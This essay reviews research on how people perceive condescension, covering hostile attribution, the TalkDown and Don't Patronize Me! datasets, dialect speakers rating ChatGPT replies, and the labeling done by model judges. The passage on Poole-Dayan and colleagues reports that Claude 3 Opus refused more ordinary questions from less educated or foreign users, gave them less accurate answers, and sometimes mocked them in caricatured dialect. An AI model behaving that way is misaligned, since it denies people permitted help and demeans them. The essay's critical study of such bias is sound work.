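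People can attribute an attitude to a machine even after hearing that someone else chose its words. If the same holds for chatbots, telling users that a company trained its model to be reassuring may not stop them from hearing "you're not broken" as the model's opinion of them. Another possible explanation is that participants interpreted the question differently for the robot. Most people assume that a human who reads out an assigned speech may privately disagree with it, but a robot has no obvious private opinion, so participants may have taken "what the speaker truly believes" to mean the position its programmers gave it. They had not ignored the information that the speech was assigned, because they judged the robot more kindly when its unpopular speech was assigned rather than chosen, which they did not do for the human.

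The experiment also differs considerably from the situation of a user who feels patronized by a model. Pepper has a face and a body, it gave an opinion about a law rather than the listener, and nobody was talking to it. Edwards and Edwards did not measure hostile attribution bias, so their results cannot show whether people who suspect other humans of bad intent also suspect machines.

No study appears to have linked hostile attribution bias to ratings of chatbot replies, though one would not be hard to run. Adults could fill in the SIP-ABQ and a measure of victim sensitivity, and in the same week rate a set of replies in a crossed design, in which every rater judges every reply. The set would include some plainly respectful replies, some plainly demeaning ones and many ambiguous ones like the San Francisco answer. Half of the raters would be told that a person wrote the replies. If Dodge's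 pattern carries over, people with high hostile attribution scores would differ from other raters mainly on the ambiguous replies. If the bias depends on believing that somebody means harm, the difference should shrink among raters who think a machine wrote the replies.

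## Two condescension datasets: TalkDown and Don't Patronize Me!

Computer scientists have collected thousands of human judgments about condescension to train programs that detect it. Much of the work in English relies on TalkDown, a dataset of Reddit comments, and Don't Patronize Me!, a dataset of paragraphs from news stories. Neither contains chatbot replies, but both had to reduce conflicting judgments to a single label, and both papers report enough detail to show what information was lost.

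### The conflicting-status account

In *TalkDown*, Wang and Potts (2019) trace condescension to two conflicting assumptions. The speaker assumes they have higher social status than the listener, and the listener assumes the speaker doesn't. In the paper's example, a remark that is friendly between friends might seem highly condescending if a customer made it to a store clerk.

This account explains how two raters can disagree without either being wrong. A beginner who asks a model about compound interest may accept that the model knows more and take a very simple explanation as help. An accountant who asks the same question to check a detail may find that explanation insulting. If raters put themselves in the user's place, each brings their own view of where they stand relative to the model, so they may rank the same replies differently.

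The account works less well when the listener accepts the lower position. Patients usually grant that their doctor knows more about medicine, but they can still resent being talked to like children. They presumably reject how far below the doctor they are supposed to be, or the idea that knowing less medicine makes them less of an adult. A model's status is also unclear. A user who thinks of it as a tool may find any reassurance from it presumptuous, while one who thinks of it as an expert may not.

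### Collecting accusations from Reddit

Wang and Potts looked for comments that somebody on Reddit had already called condescending, rather than asking people to rate how condescending a comment was. From posts made between 2006 and 2018, they extracted 2.62 million pairs of a comment and a reply in which the reply contained a word related to condescension. They wanted replies that objected to a particular remark, not ones that accused the other person in general terms, so they kept only the roughly 66,000 pairs in which the reply quoted part of the comment.

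A reply can mention condescension without accusing the person it answers. Wang and Potts therefore hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to read a sample of the pairs and answer "is B accusing A of being condescending?" In one training example, A writes "Once you've been here a while, you'll understand" and B complains that this is condescending and insulting, so the right answer is yes. In the other, A questions the assumption that everyone who shops at Walmart is working class, and B agrees and calls the assumption condescending. The right answer is no, because B is criticizing other people.

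Workers could retry the training questions as often as they liked and saw an explanation after each attempt. Wang and Potts discarded the work of those who still did not answer them correctly. The remaining workers reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.593. This is much higher than the alpha of 0.36 that Price and colleagues reported for condescension in newspaper comments, but the workers had an easier question, which was whether B had accused A of condescension. Two workers can agree that B did so and still disagree about whether B was right. The kappa therefore measures how well people agree on whether somebody complained, and is almost no evidence of how well they agree on what is condescending.

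The method also has an advantage over a panel of outside raters because each positive label begins with an unprompted reaction to a real comment, often from the person it addressed. Such reactions are valuable if differences between people show up mainly when they are emotionally involved, as the research on aggressive children hints. But TalkDown has only one such reaction per comment, from a person who chose to speak up, and no record of how other readers interpreted it.

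A bigger problem is that TalkDown's labels can miss people who felt talked down to but didn't say so. Wang and Potts ended up with 4,992 labeled pairs, 65.2% of them accusations. To get more negative examples, they added random pairs that contained no condescension-related word, and no worker checked these. In the version of the dataset that imitates ordinary traffic, with 20 negatives for every positive, at least 97% of the 65,100 negatives came from this random sample. Some of those comments probably made people feel talked down to, but they left the conversation or complained in other words. A detector trained on these labels would predict public accusations better than private irritation.

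### Expectation-maximization

Wang and Potts combined the workers' answers with expectation-maximization, an algorithm that estimates the true label of each text and the reliability of each worker at the same time. They do not spell out their version. For a yes-or-no question, the usual one works like this:

1. For each text, take the share of workers who said yes as a first estimate of the probability that the true label is yes.
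2. Use these probabilities to estimate how common true yes labels are, and each worker's hit rate and false alarm rate.
3. Recalculate the probability for each text, giving more weight to workers with many hits and few false alarms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing, then give each text the more probable label.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. If π is the overall share of yes labels, the new probability for a text is

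p = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

H is the product of one factor per worker, which is the worker's hit rate if they said yes and one minus that rate if they said no. F is the same product with false alarm rates in place of hit rates.

This works well when workers make occasional, unrelated mistakes, because one careful worker can then outweigh two careless ones, but it works badly when workers disagree consistently. Suppose five raters judge 100 chatbot replies. They all find 25 replies condescending and 50 harmless. The remaining 25 open with unrequested reassurance. Two raters always find this condescending, and the other three never do.

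| Round | Estimated false alarm rate of the two raters who object to reassurance | Probability that a reassuring reply is condescending |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 40% |
| 1 | 23% | 19% |
| 2 | 29% | 2% |
| 3 | 33% | less than 0.01% |

After three rounds, the estimated probability that these replies are condescending is practically zero, although two of the five raters (40%) find them condescending every time. The algorithm also estimates that those two raters wrongly flag about a third of all harmless replies. Both results follow from the assumptions that each text has one true label and that raters err independently. More raters would not help, because if 40% of a larger panel objected, the probability would fall even faster.

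Assuming one true label is reasonable for TalkDown, since B usually either accused A of condescension or didn't. Wang and Potts checked the resulting labels by hand and found them slightly better than majority-vote labels. But using the same method to label condescension in chatbot replies would mean assuming from the start that raters in the minority are wrong.

### How much context helped

Wang and Potts expected context to be decisive, and tested this by training BERT with and without it. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that have the label) and recall (the share of texts with the label that the detector flags), averaged over the two classes. On the test with 20 negatives per positive, the best model scored 0.684 with both the quoted remark and the preceding part of the comment, and 0.650 with only the quoted remark.

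Context helped, but "decisive" is too strong for a gain of 3.4 points. The experiment was also a weak test of the paper's own account, because the model's only context was what A had written earlier in the same comment. It had no information about who A and B were or what B had said before, which is where one would look for a clash over status.

Wang and Potts then ran the detector on 14 Reddit forums. The estimated rate of condescension was highest on a forum for jokes, at 9.2%, which they suggest may be because the detector misclassified irony as condescension. The rate was lowest on a forum for people trying to quit drinking, at 3.8%, though that estimate is based on only 910 pairs. Members of such a forum presumably offer each other a lot of reassurance. They may welcome it, or they may be unlikely to accuse each other of condescension, and a detector trained on accusations can't distinguish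 between these explanations.

### Judging texts about other people

*Don't Patronize Me!* (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2020) covers condescension toward people who are not part of the conversation. The dataset contains 10,637 paragraphs from news stories published in 20 English-speaking countries between 2010 and 2018. Each paragraph includes one of ten keywords, such as "homeless", "refugee" or "poor families". A paragraph counts as condescending if it shows a superior attitude toward people in these groups or treats them as objects of pity. The writer often means well. Openly hostile paragraphs don't count, nor do paragraphs that only describe hardship, however starkly.

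Wang and Potts describe condescension as involving a listener who rejects the speaker's claim to higher status. Don't Patronize Me! doesn't require anyone to object. Two annotators with backgrounds in fields such as communication and media read every paragraph, and a third acted as referee. They judged how a paragraph portrayed refugees, for example, not how it felt to be the refugee in the story. Many refugees might find a paragraph with the highest score unobjectionable, or be offended by one that neither annotator flagged.

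The annotators also marked the condescending phrases and sorted them into seven categories.

| Category | What the writer does | Example | Phrases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced power relations | Poses as the one who can help, or grants people what is already theirs | "They also have the right to love" | 1,307 | 58% |
| Compassion | Uses flowery language to arouse pity | "awaiting their fate" | 888 | 66% |
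| Presupposition | Relies on stereotypes or unsupported assumptions | "If the economy fills with women, it will develop beautifully" | 347 | 53% |
| Authority voice | Speaks for a group or advises it about its own situation | "Accepting their situation is the first step to having a normal life" | 327 | 48% |
| Metaphor | Softens a hardship with a figure of speech | "their race to a worthy future" | 319 | 53% |
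| Shallow solution | Presents a small act of charity as the answer to a deep problem | Sleeping outside for one night to fight homelessness | 302 | 57% |
| The poorer, the merrier | Praises people for qualities that hardship supposedly gives them | "refugees are wonderful people" | 64 | 67% |

Some of these categories would also apply to chatbots. GPT-5.2 Instant's offer to "diagnose this properly" resembles the authority voice, and its "you're not broken" could count as a presupposition. The annotators agreed least about the authority voice, so raters of model replies may find it difficult too. Other categories require a writer to address one group about another, which is uncommon when a user asks a model about their own life.

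### From two opinions to one label

Pérez-Almendros and colleagues found it harder than expected to decide which paragraphs were condescending, so they let the two main annotators choose between 0 (not condescending), 1 (borderline) and 2 (clearly condescending). Kappa across the three labels was 0.41. It rose to 0.61 when they left out every paragraph that either annotator had called borderline, but the remaining paragraphs were easier to label. The annotators gave opposite labels to 590 paragraphs, with one choosing 0 and the other 2. In a slightly smaller later release of the dataset, both chose 2 on only 391.

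The researchers added the two labels together to get a five-point scale, and sent the 590 contradictory cases to the referee. They then reduced the scale to yes or no. Ramponi and Leonardelli (2022), in *DH-FBK at SemEval-2022 Task 4*, give the counts for the later release:

| Two annotators' labels | Referee's verdict if the labels were 0 and 2 | Score | Paragraphs | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
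| 0 and 0 | – | 0 | 8,529 | No |
| 0 and 1 | Not condescending | 1 | 947 | No |
| 1 and 1 | Borderline | 2 | 144 | Yes |
| 1 and 2 | Clearly condescending | 3 | 458 | Yes |
| 2 and 2 | – | 4 | 391 | Yes |

Adding the labels removes the record of which annotator gave which label. Both annotators read every paragraph, so their separate labels would show whether one of them was generally harsher, but the combined score is the same for 0 and 1 as for 1 and 0. The combined score also doesn't distinguish uncertainty from disagreement. A score of 3 can mean that the annotators nearly agreed, or that they contradicted each other and the referee sided with the harsher one.

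The yes-or-no label discards even more information. At least one annotator saw possible or clear condescension in 1,940 paragraphs, but nearly half of those (947) get the same label as paragraphs in which no annotator saw any. A paragraph that both annotators called borderline also gets the same label as one that both found clearly condescending. An evaluation of chatbot replies that used this rule could report no condescension in a reply that one of its two raters found plainly demeaning.

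Some of the information discarded in the final step is useful. Klemen and Robnik-Šikonja (2022), in *ULFRI at SemEval-2022 Task 4*, turned the five scores into probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and trained detectors to predict those instead of a yes or no. F1 for the basic detector rose from 0.556 to 0.570. Of 15 detectors, 13 improved and two stayed the same. They still graded every detector against the yes-or-no labels, so the gain shows that knowing about disagreement helps to predict the single label, but not how well a detector could predict the spread of opinion itself. The dataset is poorly suited to testing that because it has only two or three opinions per paragraph.

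Ramponi and Leonardelli also trained a detector on the five-point scores, and it did worst on paragraphs with a score of 2. They suggest that annotators' uncertainty hurts detectors more than disagreement does, because a 2 usually means that both annotators were unsure. This is plausible, but paragraphs also got a 2 when the two annotators contradicted each other and the referee was unsure.

### SemEval 2022

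Don't Patronize Me! became widely known through a contest at SemEval, an annual series of competitions in automatic language analysis. Perez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2022) report in *SemEval-2022 Task 4* that 77 teams took part. The best detector, a combination of several language models, reached an F1 of 65.1% for the condescending class, compared with 49.1% for the organizers' baseline. About a third of the paragraphs it flagged were not labeled condescending, and it missed about a third of those that were. The organizers had removed paragraphs with a score of 2 from the test, so the contest did not test detectors on some of the most ambiguous cases.

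The organizers had expected condescension to be harder to detect than it was. Perez-Almendros and Schockaert offer an explanation in *Identifying Condescending Language*. Some paragraphs are condescending because of their wording, such as "we have a moral responsibility", and a detector can learn such wording from examples about any group. Others are condescending because of what they say. Perez-Almendros and Schockaert include calling young immigrants "Dreamers" among these, and a detector is likely to recognize that only if it has seen similar examples.

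To test the idea, they removed one group at a time from the training data and tested the detector on paragraphs about that group. For migrants and immigrants, F1 fell from 43.6% to 25.3%. For most other groups it changed little, and for women it rose from 31.5% to 41.7%. Almost none of the training paragraphs about women were labeled condescending, so the detector may have learned to treat words associated with women as a sign that a text was not condescending. The results for single groups are uncertain because the test set had only 29 condescending paragraphs about migrants and immigrants and 22 about women. Still, a detector that can lose this much performance when the subject changes within the news may not work on a chatbot's dating advice.

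### Chinese corpora and the gap for chatbots

Researchers have since built similar datasets in Chinese. CCPC contains posts from the social media platforms Weibo and Zhihu, graded by how toxic the condescension is. *Towards Patronizing and Condescending Language in Chinese Videos* (2024) introduced a set of videos from the platform Bilibili, which three annotators labeled for condescension toward six groups, including disabled people, the elderly and single-parent families. Its definition of condescension includes falsely sympathetic or hypocritical remarks, so annotators have to judge sincerity. In the English news dataset, sincere writers can also be condescending, so detection scores in the two languages don't measure quite the same thing.

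Yang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *CPCLDetector*, expanded the video dataset and added 103,000 comment entries, which they used to help a detector understand the videos. The comments could also be evidence of how different people reacted to the same video. That would bring the dataset closer to measuring perceived condescension, although commenters are as self-selected as the accusers on Reddit.

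In *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026) trained BERT on the English news paragraphs and reached an F1 of 0.528 on paragraphs they had set aside. They plan to adapt the system to CCPC. The model performed better when they first removed stopwords, very common words that carry little meaning by themselves. Standard lists of stopwords include "you" and "not", so a detector that works this way might reduce "you're not broken" to little more than "broken". That could be harmless in a news story about refugees, but it would ruin a test of how a chatbot addresses its users.

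No detector trained on any of these datasets appears to have been validated on chatbot replies. The tone judge in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* labels AI answers, and its prompt gives "This is very easy, you just need to..." as an example of patronizing language. But its labels would also need to be compared with users' reactions, just as a trained detector's would.

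Even if a detector transferred perfectly to chatbot replies, most of the replies it flagged could be false positives if condescension were rare. In the SemEval test set, 317 of 3,832 paragraphs were labeled condescending. The winning detector flagged about 66% of these and about 3% of the rest. If it had the same rates on chatbot replies, and 1% of those replies were condescending, only about one in six flagged replies would be condescending. To measure how well a detector performs in practice, researchers would have to sample replies from ordinary conversations, have several people who might receive such replies rate each one, and compare the detector's scores with the share of raters who felt talked down to.

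## Dialect speakers rating ChatGPT's replies

*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few studies to measure perceived condescension directly. People rated how condescending ChatGPT's replies were. The raters spoke the same variety of English as the person each reply addressed, so they belonged to the group that the reply might demean.

The study covered ten varieties of English. Standard American and Standard British English have by far the most prestige worldwide. The other eight were African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English. People who speak non-standard varieties face discrimination in housing, employment and education, and Fleisig and colleagues expected ChatGPT to treat them worse too.

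### From letters to ratings

The researchers began with about 50 everyday messages per variety, such as family news or travel questions, all written by speakers of that variety. They told GPT-3.5 Turbo to reply as the recipient. It mostly replied in standard English, even to messages in varieties such as Jamaican English. Its replies kept 78% of the distinctive features that the researchers had found in the American messages and 72% of those in the British ones, but only 2% to 16% in the other eight varieties. These figures overstate the gap a little, because the features counted as distinctively American include ordinary grammar such as "she eats", which almost any standard reply contains.

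Fleisig and colleagues then collected replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, adding an instruction to match the sender's dialect, formality and tone. They recruited at least 11 speakers of each variety (14.2 on average) through the survey site Prolific. Each rater read 12 messages with their replies. Six of the replies were ordinary ones from GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had each written three with the added instruction. At most two raters judged each reply. In total, the raters judged 879 examples on nine five-point scales: stereotyping, demeaning content, condescension, formality, comprehension, naturalness, warmth, friendliness and respect.

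For condescension, raters judged how far the "fictional writer" of the reply was treating the other person as less intelligent, inferior or less important. This is very close to perceived condescension as defined above. But the form also said that ChatGPT had written the reply, so raters could imagine either a relative answering a letter or a machine pretending to be one. In a sample form for Jamaican English, the reply to someone who has moved and started school includes "Friends will come in time, don't worry." This is ordinary comfort from an aunt, but it might seem as presumptuous as "you're not broken" when it comes from a chatbot.

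The raters were also judging replies addressed to other people. They shared a dialect with those people, but the replies were not about the raters' own lives. Those people might have given quite different ratings if sensitivity to slights against oneself is as loosely related to sensitivity to slights against others as the German survey of justice sensitivity suggests.

### More condescending and more respectful

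The main comparison uses only the ordinary GPT-3.5 replies. Speakers of the eight non-standard varieties rated these differently, on average, from speakers of the two standard ones:

| Quality of the reply | Average rating for non-standard varieties, compared with standard ones |
|---|---|
| Demeaning | 25% higher |
| Stereotyping | 19% higher |
| Condescending | 15% higher |
| Respectful | 10% higher |
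| Understood the message | 9% lower |
| Natural | 8% lower |

All six differences were statistically significant. Average condescension was higher for every non-standard variety than for either standard one, and highest for Jamaican and Singaporean English.

The percentages seem to compare average ratings, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.3 on the five-point scale would be 15%. They do not mean that 15% more people felt talked down to. The same 0.3-point rise from an average of 1.2 would be 25%, so the gap for demeaning content may be no larger in points than the gap for condescension.

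GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are both long out of date, though DW was still quoting the 15% and 25% figures in an article that also covers an incident from July 2025. The study has no comparable figures for GPT-4, which only wrote imitative replies. Condescension ratings did not change significantly when GPT-3.5 imitated the sender, or when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 as the imitator. Stereotyping rose by 9% with the first change and by another 18% with the second. One Singaporean rater found the "super exaggerated Singlish" of one reply slightly cringeworthy.

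The result for respect makes it hard to treat respect as the opposite of condescension. A developer who had asked only about respect would have concluded that ChatGPT treated dialect speakers better than it treated speakers of standard English.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest that the raters may have perceived standard English as inherently more respectful. Later studies give this some support. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers chose which of two replies better represented how a model should answer in their dialect. In their comments, they favored versions with lighter dialect features, and one comment about Nigerian English called the heavier version overly informal. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), some speakers of African American English said that an agent using their dialect sounded like a prank, while others found it more fun. Both findings suggest that many people expect some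 formality from an assistant, though neither is a measure of respect. A reply in careful standard English could meet that expectation and still treat the reader as inferior.

Different replies may also have produced the two gaps. Suppose every reply to a standard message scores 2 for condescension and 3 for respect, while half of the replies to dialect messages score 1 and 5 and the other half score 4 and 2. The dialect messages then average 2.5 for condescension and 3.5 for respect, both higher than the standard messages, even though the more condescending replies are the less respectful ones. Ruling this out would require comparing the two ratings reply by reply. The averages do show that reversing a group's respect score does not reliably estimate its condescension score.

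### What the 15% gap could mean

Jamaican raters judged only replies to Jamaican messages, and British raters judged only replies to British ones. The gap between their ratings could come from the replies, the raters, or both. The invented averages below show three possibilities. In each, British raters give 2.0 to replies to British messages and Jamaican raters give 2.3 to replies to Jamaican messages, so a study with this design could not tell the three possibilities apart.

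| Explanation | British raters, replies to British messages | British raters, replies to Jamaican messages | Jamaican raters, replies to British messages | Jamaican raters, replies to Jamaican messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The replies differ | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Jamaican raters are more severe | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Jamaican raters notice something that British raters miss | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

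The explanations call for different responses. If the replies differ, the model writes more condescendingly to Jamaicans, and its developer should try to change that. If Jamaican raters are more severe, the model may treat everyone alike. If the replies contain something condescending that only Jamaican readers recognize, a panel of British raters would have missed it. In all three cases, Jamaican raters found the replies to Jamaican messages more condescending than British raters found the replies to British messages, and the 2.3 is a fair measure of how the Jamaican raters took those replies.

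Groups can also differ in how much of a scale they use. If one group avoids the ends, it will give higher scores to qualities most people rate near 1, such as demeaning content, and lower scores to qualities most people rate near 5. This habit could explain most of the differences Fleisig and colleagues found, but probably not the higher respect ratings. A general preference for high numbers cannot explain the lower ratings for comprehension and naturalness. So no single habit explains the whole pattern, which is some evidence that the replies, or the way people read them, really did differ.

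The messages were another source of differences. Those in the two standard varieties came from Reddit forums about cities, whereas most of the others were private letters or text messages. The researchers had wanted to use Twitter throughout but lost access to its data. A homesick cousin's letter needs a different reply from a stranger's question about apartments, and it leaves more room for unrequested comfort. ChatGPT may also answer the letter more courteously, which could raise the respect ratings. The nearly matching scores for American and British English don't show whether the type of message affected the ratings, because both sets came from Reddit.

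Prolific was available mainly in richer countries, so many of the raters lived in Europe or North America even if their variety of English came from elsewhere. A Nigerian in London has probably heard strangers praise their English more often than one in Lagos, so the two might rate the same reply differently.

Two raters per reply are also too few to show how people disagree about it. Suppose 30% of Jamaican speakers would find a reply condescending. Two randomly chosen raters would both accept it 49% of the time, both object 9% of the time, and split 42% of the time. If half of speakers would object, the raters would split 50% of the time, so a split does little to distinguish the two cases. The raters' written comments suggest opinions within a group did vary. One Nigerian rater was glad that ChatGPT was "almost thinking and responding like people like me", and another felt stereotyped.

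### Later studies of dialect bias

Most later studies have measured how models judge dialect speakers rather than how dialect speakers judge a model's replies. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini. GPT-4o translated 350 Wikipedia articles from seven German dialects, such as Bavarian and Low German, into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. The researchers then showed a model both versions of a text as the work of two writers and asked it to assign adjectives such as "educated" and "illiterate" to one writer or the other.

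The resulting score runs from -1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic association and 1 means that the model assigned every adjective to the writer the stereotype suggests. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for the stereotype that dialect speakers are uneducated. Bui and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions about the writers, such as which one should visit a career-fair stall for psychiatrists and which one a stall for farmworkers. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on decisions about education, meaning that about 95% of them followed the stereotype. For every trait except friendliness, the models showed more bias against dialect than against standard German that the researchers had filled with random errors, so they were not just reacting to unfamiliar spelling.

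This study measured the opinion of the writer that a model produces when prompted for one. That opinion could make the model's ordinary replies condescending, but it may not. No person rated a reply, so the study did not measure perceived condescension.

Several studies also had models judge people by their dialect or accent. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models rated writers of African American English texts as less educated, and 16 rated them as less intelligent. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), ten models judged speakers of four dialects in housing scenarios and penalized African American English. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models score tweets for traits, singly and in pairs, and, as its title says, dialect bias was greater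 in the side-by-side comparisons. Schlosser (2026), in *Accent bias*, reports that Chinese and Nigerian speakers got lower scores than American and British ones from Google's and OpenAI's speech models, although all of them read the same script.

Models' judgments of a dialect's speakers seem to be a poor substitute for measuring how condescending those speakers find the models' replies. In the 2024 study, speakers of African American English rated ChatGPT's replies as more condescending than speakers of standard English did, but no more stereotyping, and as less demeaning than speakers of most other non-standard varieties did. This surprised Fleisig and colleagues, because earlier research had found strong bias against the dialect in models' judgments of its speakers. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is not clean, but a model can apparently be biased when judging people who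 speak a dialect and still write replies they find fairly inoffensive.

*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) used a readability formula to compare models' explanations and found that models adjusted them when the question was in African American English. A version of Llama 3.1 8B without safeguards answered these questions with explanations that scored 11% higher for ease of reading than the ordinary version's. Some readers might find the simpler explanations condescending, but the formula measures only the wording.

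Chatbots also still tend to answer in standard English. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, wrote 287 requests and put each one into several varieties without changing its content. They scored how far a model's replies moved toward the user's variety, with 0 for no movement and 1 for replies that differed as much as the requests did. Five deployed chatbots scored at most 0.009 for African American English, but between 0.116 and 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin. Training probably contributes to this. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models, which score replies during training, often scored mainstream English higher than African American English and steered conversations toward mainstream English. Neither team asked users whether a reply in standard English felt condescending, respectful, or both.

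### Several groups rating the same replies

A better study would use matched messages like those of Kou and colleagues, with the same content in, for example, Jamaican and standard British English. Speakers of each variety should write or correct the messages, since rule-based conversions can sound wrong to native readers. A current model would answer every message without any instruction to imitate. Jamaican and British raters would judge all the replies in a crossed design, which would fill in the two missing columns of the table of invented averages.

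The researchers could also swap some of the replies, showing the answer to the British version of a message under the Jamaican version, and the reverse. If a reply seems condescending only under the Jamaican message, something besides its wording is contributing. Raters may be reacting to what the reply implies about a person who writes that way, or to a standard reply that ignores how the person wrote. British raters who can't follow the Jamaican message would need a translation, and some Jamaican raters should see it too, to check whether it changes how the reply comes across.

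Each group needs many raters. In *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024), an Indian and a British annotator labeled the variety of English in the same 150 reviews. They agreed on only 62 (a kappa of 0.191), and each leaned toward their own country's variety. With one annotator from each country, the difference could just as well be between two people as between two groups.

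If 50 Jamaican raters judged a reply and 30% found it condescending, the margin of error would still be about 13 percentage points. The 2024 study collected roughly 1,700 ratings on each scale. With 50 raters from each of two groups, that many ratings would cover only about 17 replies. Covering more replies with the same number of ratings would mean using fewer raters for each, which would make the estimates less precise.

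## Condescension counted by researchers and by model judges

Recruiting dozens of raters for every reply is expensive, so researchers often label replies themselves or have a language model do it. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) labeled replies themselves in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, which tested whether chatbots answer the same question differently depending on who seems to be asking. They put a short first-person biography before each question and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. The users included Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist with a Harvard PhD, and Alexei, who had little schooling in his Russian village and enjoys fishing and fixing old cars.

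The researchers put 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, with and without the biographies. Claude's results varied most. On the science questions, it got 95.6% right with no biography and 69.3% right when the biography described an Iranian with little education. It also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% with no biography.

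The researchers then read the refusals and looked for "condescending, patronizing, or mocking language". They found it in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users, but in less than 1% of its responses to highly educated users and less than 1% of the other models' responses.

### What the 43.74% counts

The 43.74% is most likely a share of refusals, not of all replies. According to the paper, the researchers labeled responses "in the case of refusals", and MIT News describes the figure the same way in *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* (2026). NDTV left this out and reported that Claude used patronizing language 43.7% of the time for less educated users, which sounds like nearly half of all replies. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.0% of those from less educated Americans. If 43.74% of the refusals in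 each group were condescending, then 4.8% and 1.3% of all replies to these groups were condescending refusals.

Even this reading doesn't fit all the evidence. In the version published in 2026, Poole-Dayan and colleagues define a refusal as a response that doesn't endorse any of the answer choices. But one of their examples of a condescending reply tells Alexei "Bar graph is right answer", which is an answer. They may have labeled some replies that weren't refusals, or mistakenly counted some answers as refusals. Claude could also have been condescending in replies that weren't refusals, so 4.8% and 1.3% may underestimate how often it was condescending overall.

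The comparison with GPT-4 shows little if the figure covers only refusals. GPT-4 refused 0.03% of questions from less educated foreign users, or about two per biography over the study's four runs. In that case, "less than 1%" can only mean that no refusals were condescending, and GPT-4 refused so rarely that it had little chance to be condescending.

The paper also doesn't report how many of the three researchers labeled each reply, how often they agreed, or whether they could see the biographies while labeling. Hiding the biographies might not have helped much, because some of Claude's replies mention the user's village or address him as Alexei.

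### When researchers' labels are enough

One careful reader is probably enough to judge some of these replies. When asked what a monkey would learn in a human household, Claude began "I tink da monkey gonna learn ta interact wit da humans". In another reply, it said it was speaking in "simple, broken English". Claude may have been playing the person in the biography rather than addressing him, since one refusal includes "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". But either way, most people who introduced themselves and got back a caricature of their speech would probably feel mocked.

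Raters could more easily disagree about other refusals. When Alexei asked a science question about bombs, Claude declined and offered to talk about fishing, nature, folk music or travel instead. One reader might find this friendly, while another might take it as a hint to stick to village matters. Unrequested reassurance such as "you're not broken" is at least as open to interpretation.

Suppose 40 of 100 refusals use mock dialect and the other 60 politely change the subject to fishing. A researcher who objects only to the dialect would report 40% condescension, and one who objects to both would report 100%. If all readers object to the dialect and 30% object to the change of subject, the average reader would find 58 of the 100 condescending. Neither researcher's count would give that figure. Separate counts for caricature and for polite deflection would have shown how much the 43.74% depends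 on the labelers' taste.

Researchers' labels are more trustworthy for large differences between groups. A stricter labeler would probably raise the figures for both Alexei and Dr. Williams, but it's hard to see how strictness alone could explain the gap between less than 1% and 44%. The result is therefore good evidence that Claude 3 Opus treated the two kinds of user differently, even if the exact rate is doubtful.

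By comparing replies across users, researchers can also find unequal treatment that a user can't see. Claude refused to tell a less educated user when ovulation usually occurs, but answered correctly for others. The user would see only a polite suggestion to ask a doctor, and might not feel talked down to until he learned that a neuroscientist got the answer. Such comparisons don't measure perceived condescension, however.

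No one with the traits in the biographies rated the replies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues say that measuring effects on actual users was outside the study's scope. In Fleisig and colleagues' study, by contrast, dialect speakers rated the replies. The users were also invented. GPT-4 wrote several of the biographies, some after being asked for someone "very uneducated" who "speaks poor English", and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such portraits tend toward caricature. A real user would rarely introduce himself as Alexei does. The GPT-4 and Claude versions date from early 2024, so the percentages don't describe the assistants people use now.

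### One tone label per reply

A model judge can label thousands of replies cheaply, but only with the labels its prompt allows. The single-label tone judge in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* had to pick the most dominant of six labels: supportive, neutral, patronizing, dismissive, moralizing, or condescending and reproachful. Anyone counting condescending replies would have to add the counts for at least two of these, "over_simplified_patronizing" and "condescending_reproachful".

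A bigger problem with the dominant-tone rule is that a developer could lower the patronizing count by making patronizing replies warmer. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 replies explain things far too simply, in an otherwise neutral tone, and the judge labels all 20 patronizing. The developer then trains the model to add encouragement, which becomes the dominant tone in 15 of those replies. The patronizing count drops from 20 to 5, although all 20 explanations are as simple as before. Some readers might even find the new versions worse.

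To check the judge, one of the study's co-authors labeled 150 replies without seeing the judge's labels. The two agreed about tone 92% of the time in the fairness tests and 64% of the time in the security tests. These rates fit samples of 25 replies each, with 23 and 16 agreements. With so few replies, the true security rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 80%. The researchers don't report kappa for tone, which would correct for chance agreement. Both audio models mostly sounded neutral when the request was harmless, so high raw agreement was likely by chance.

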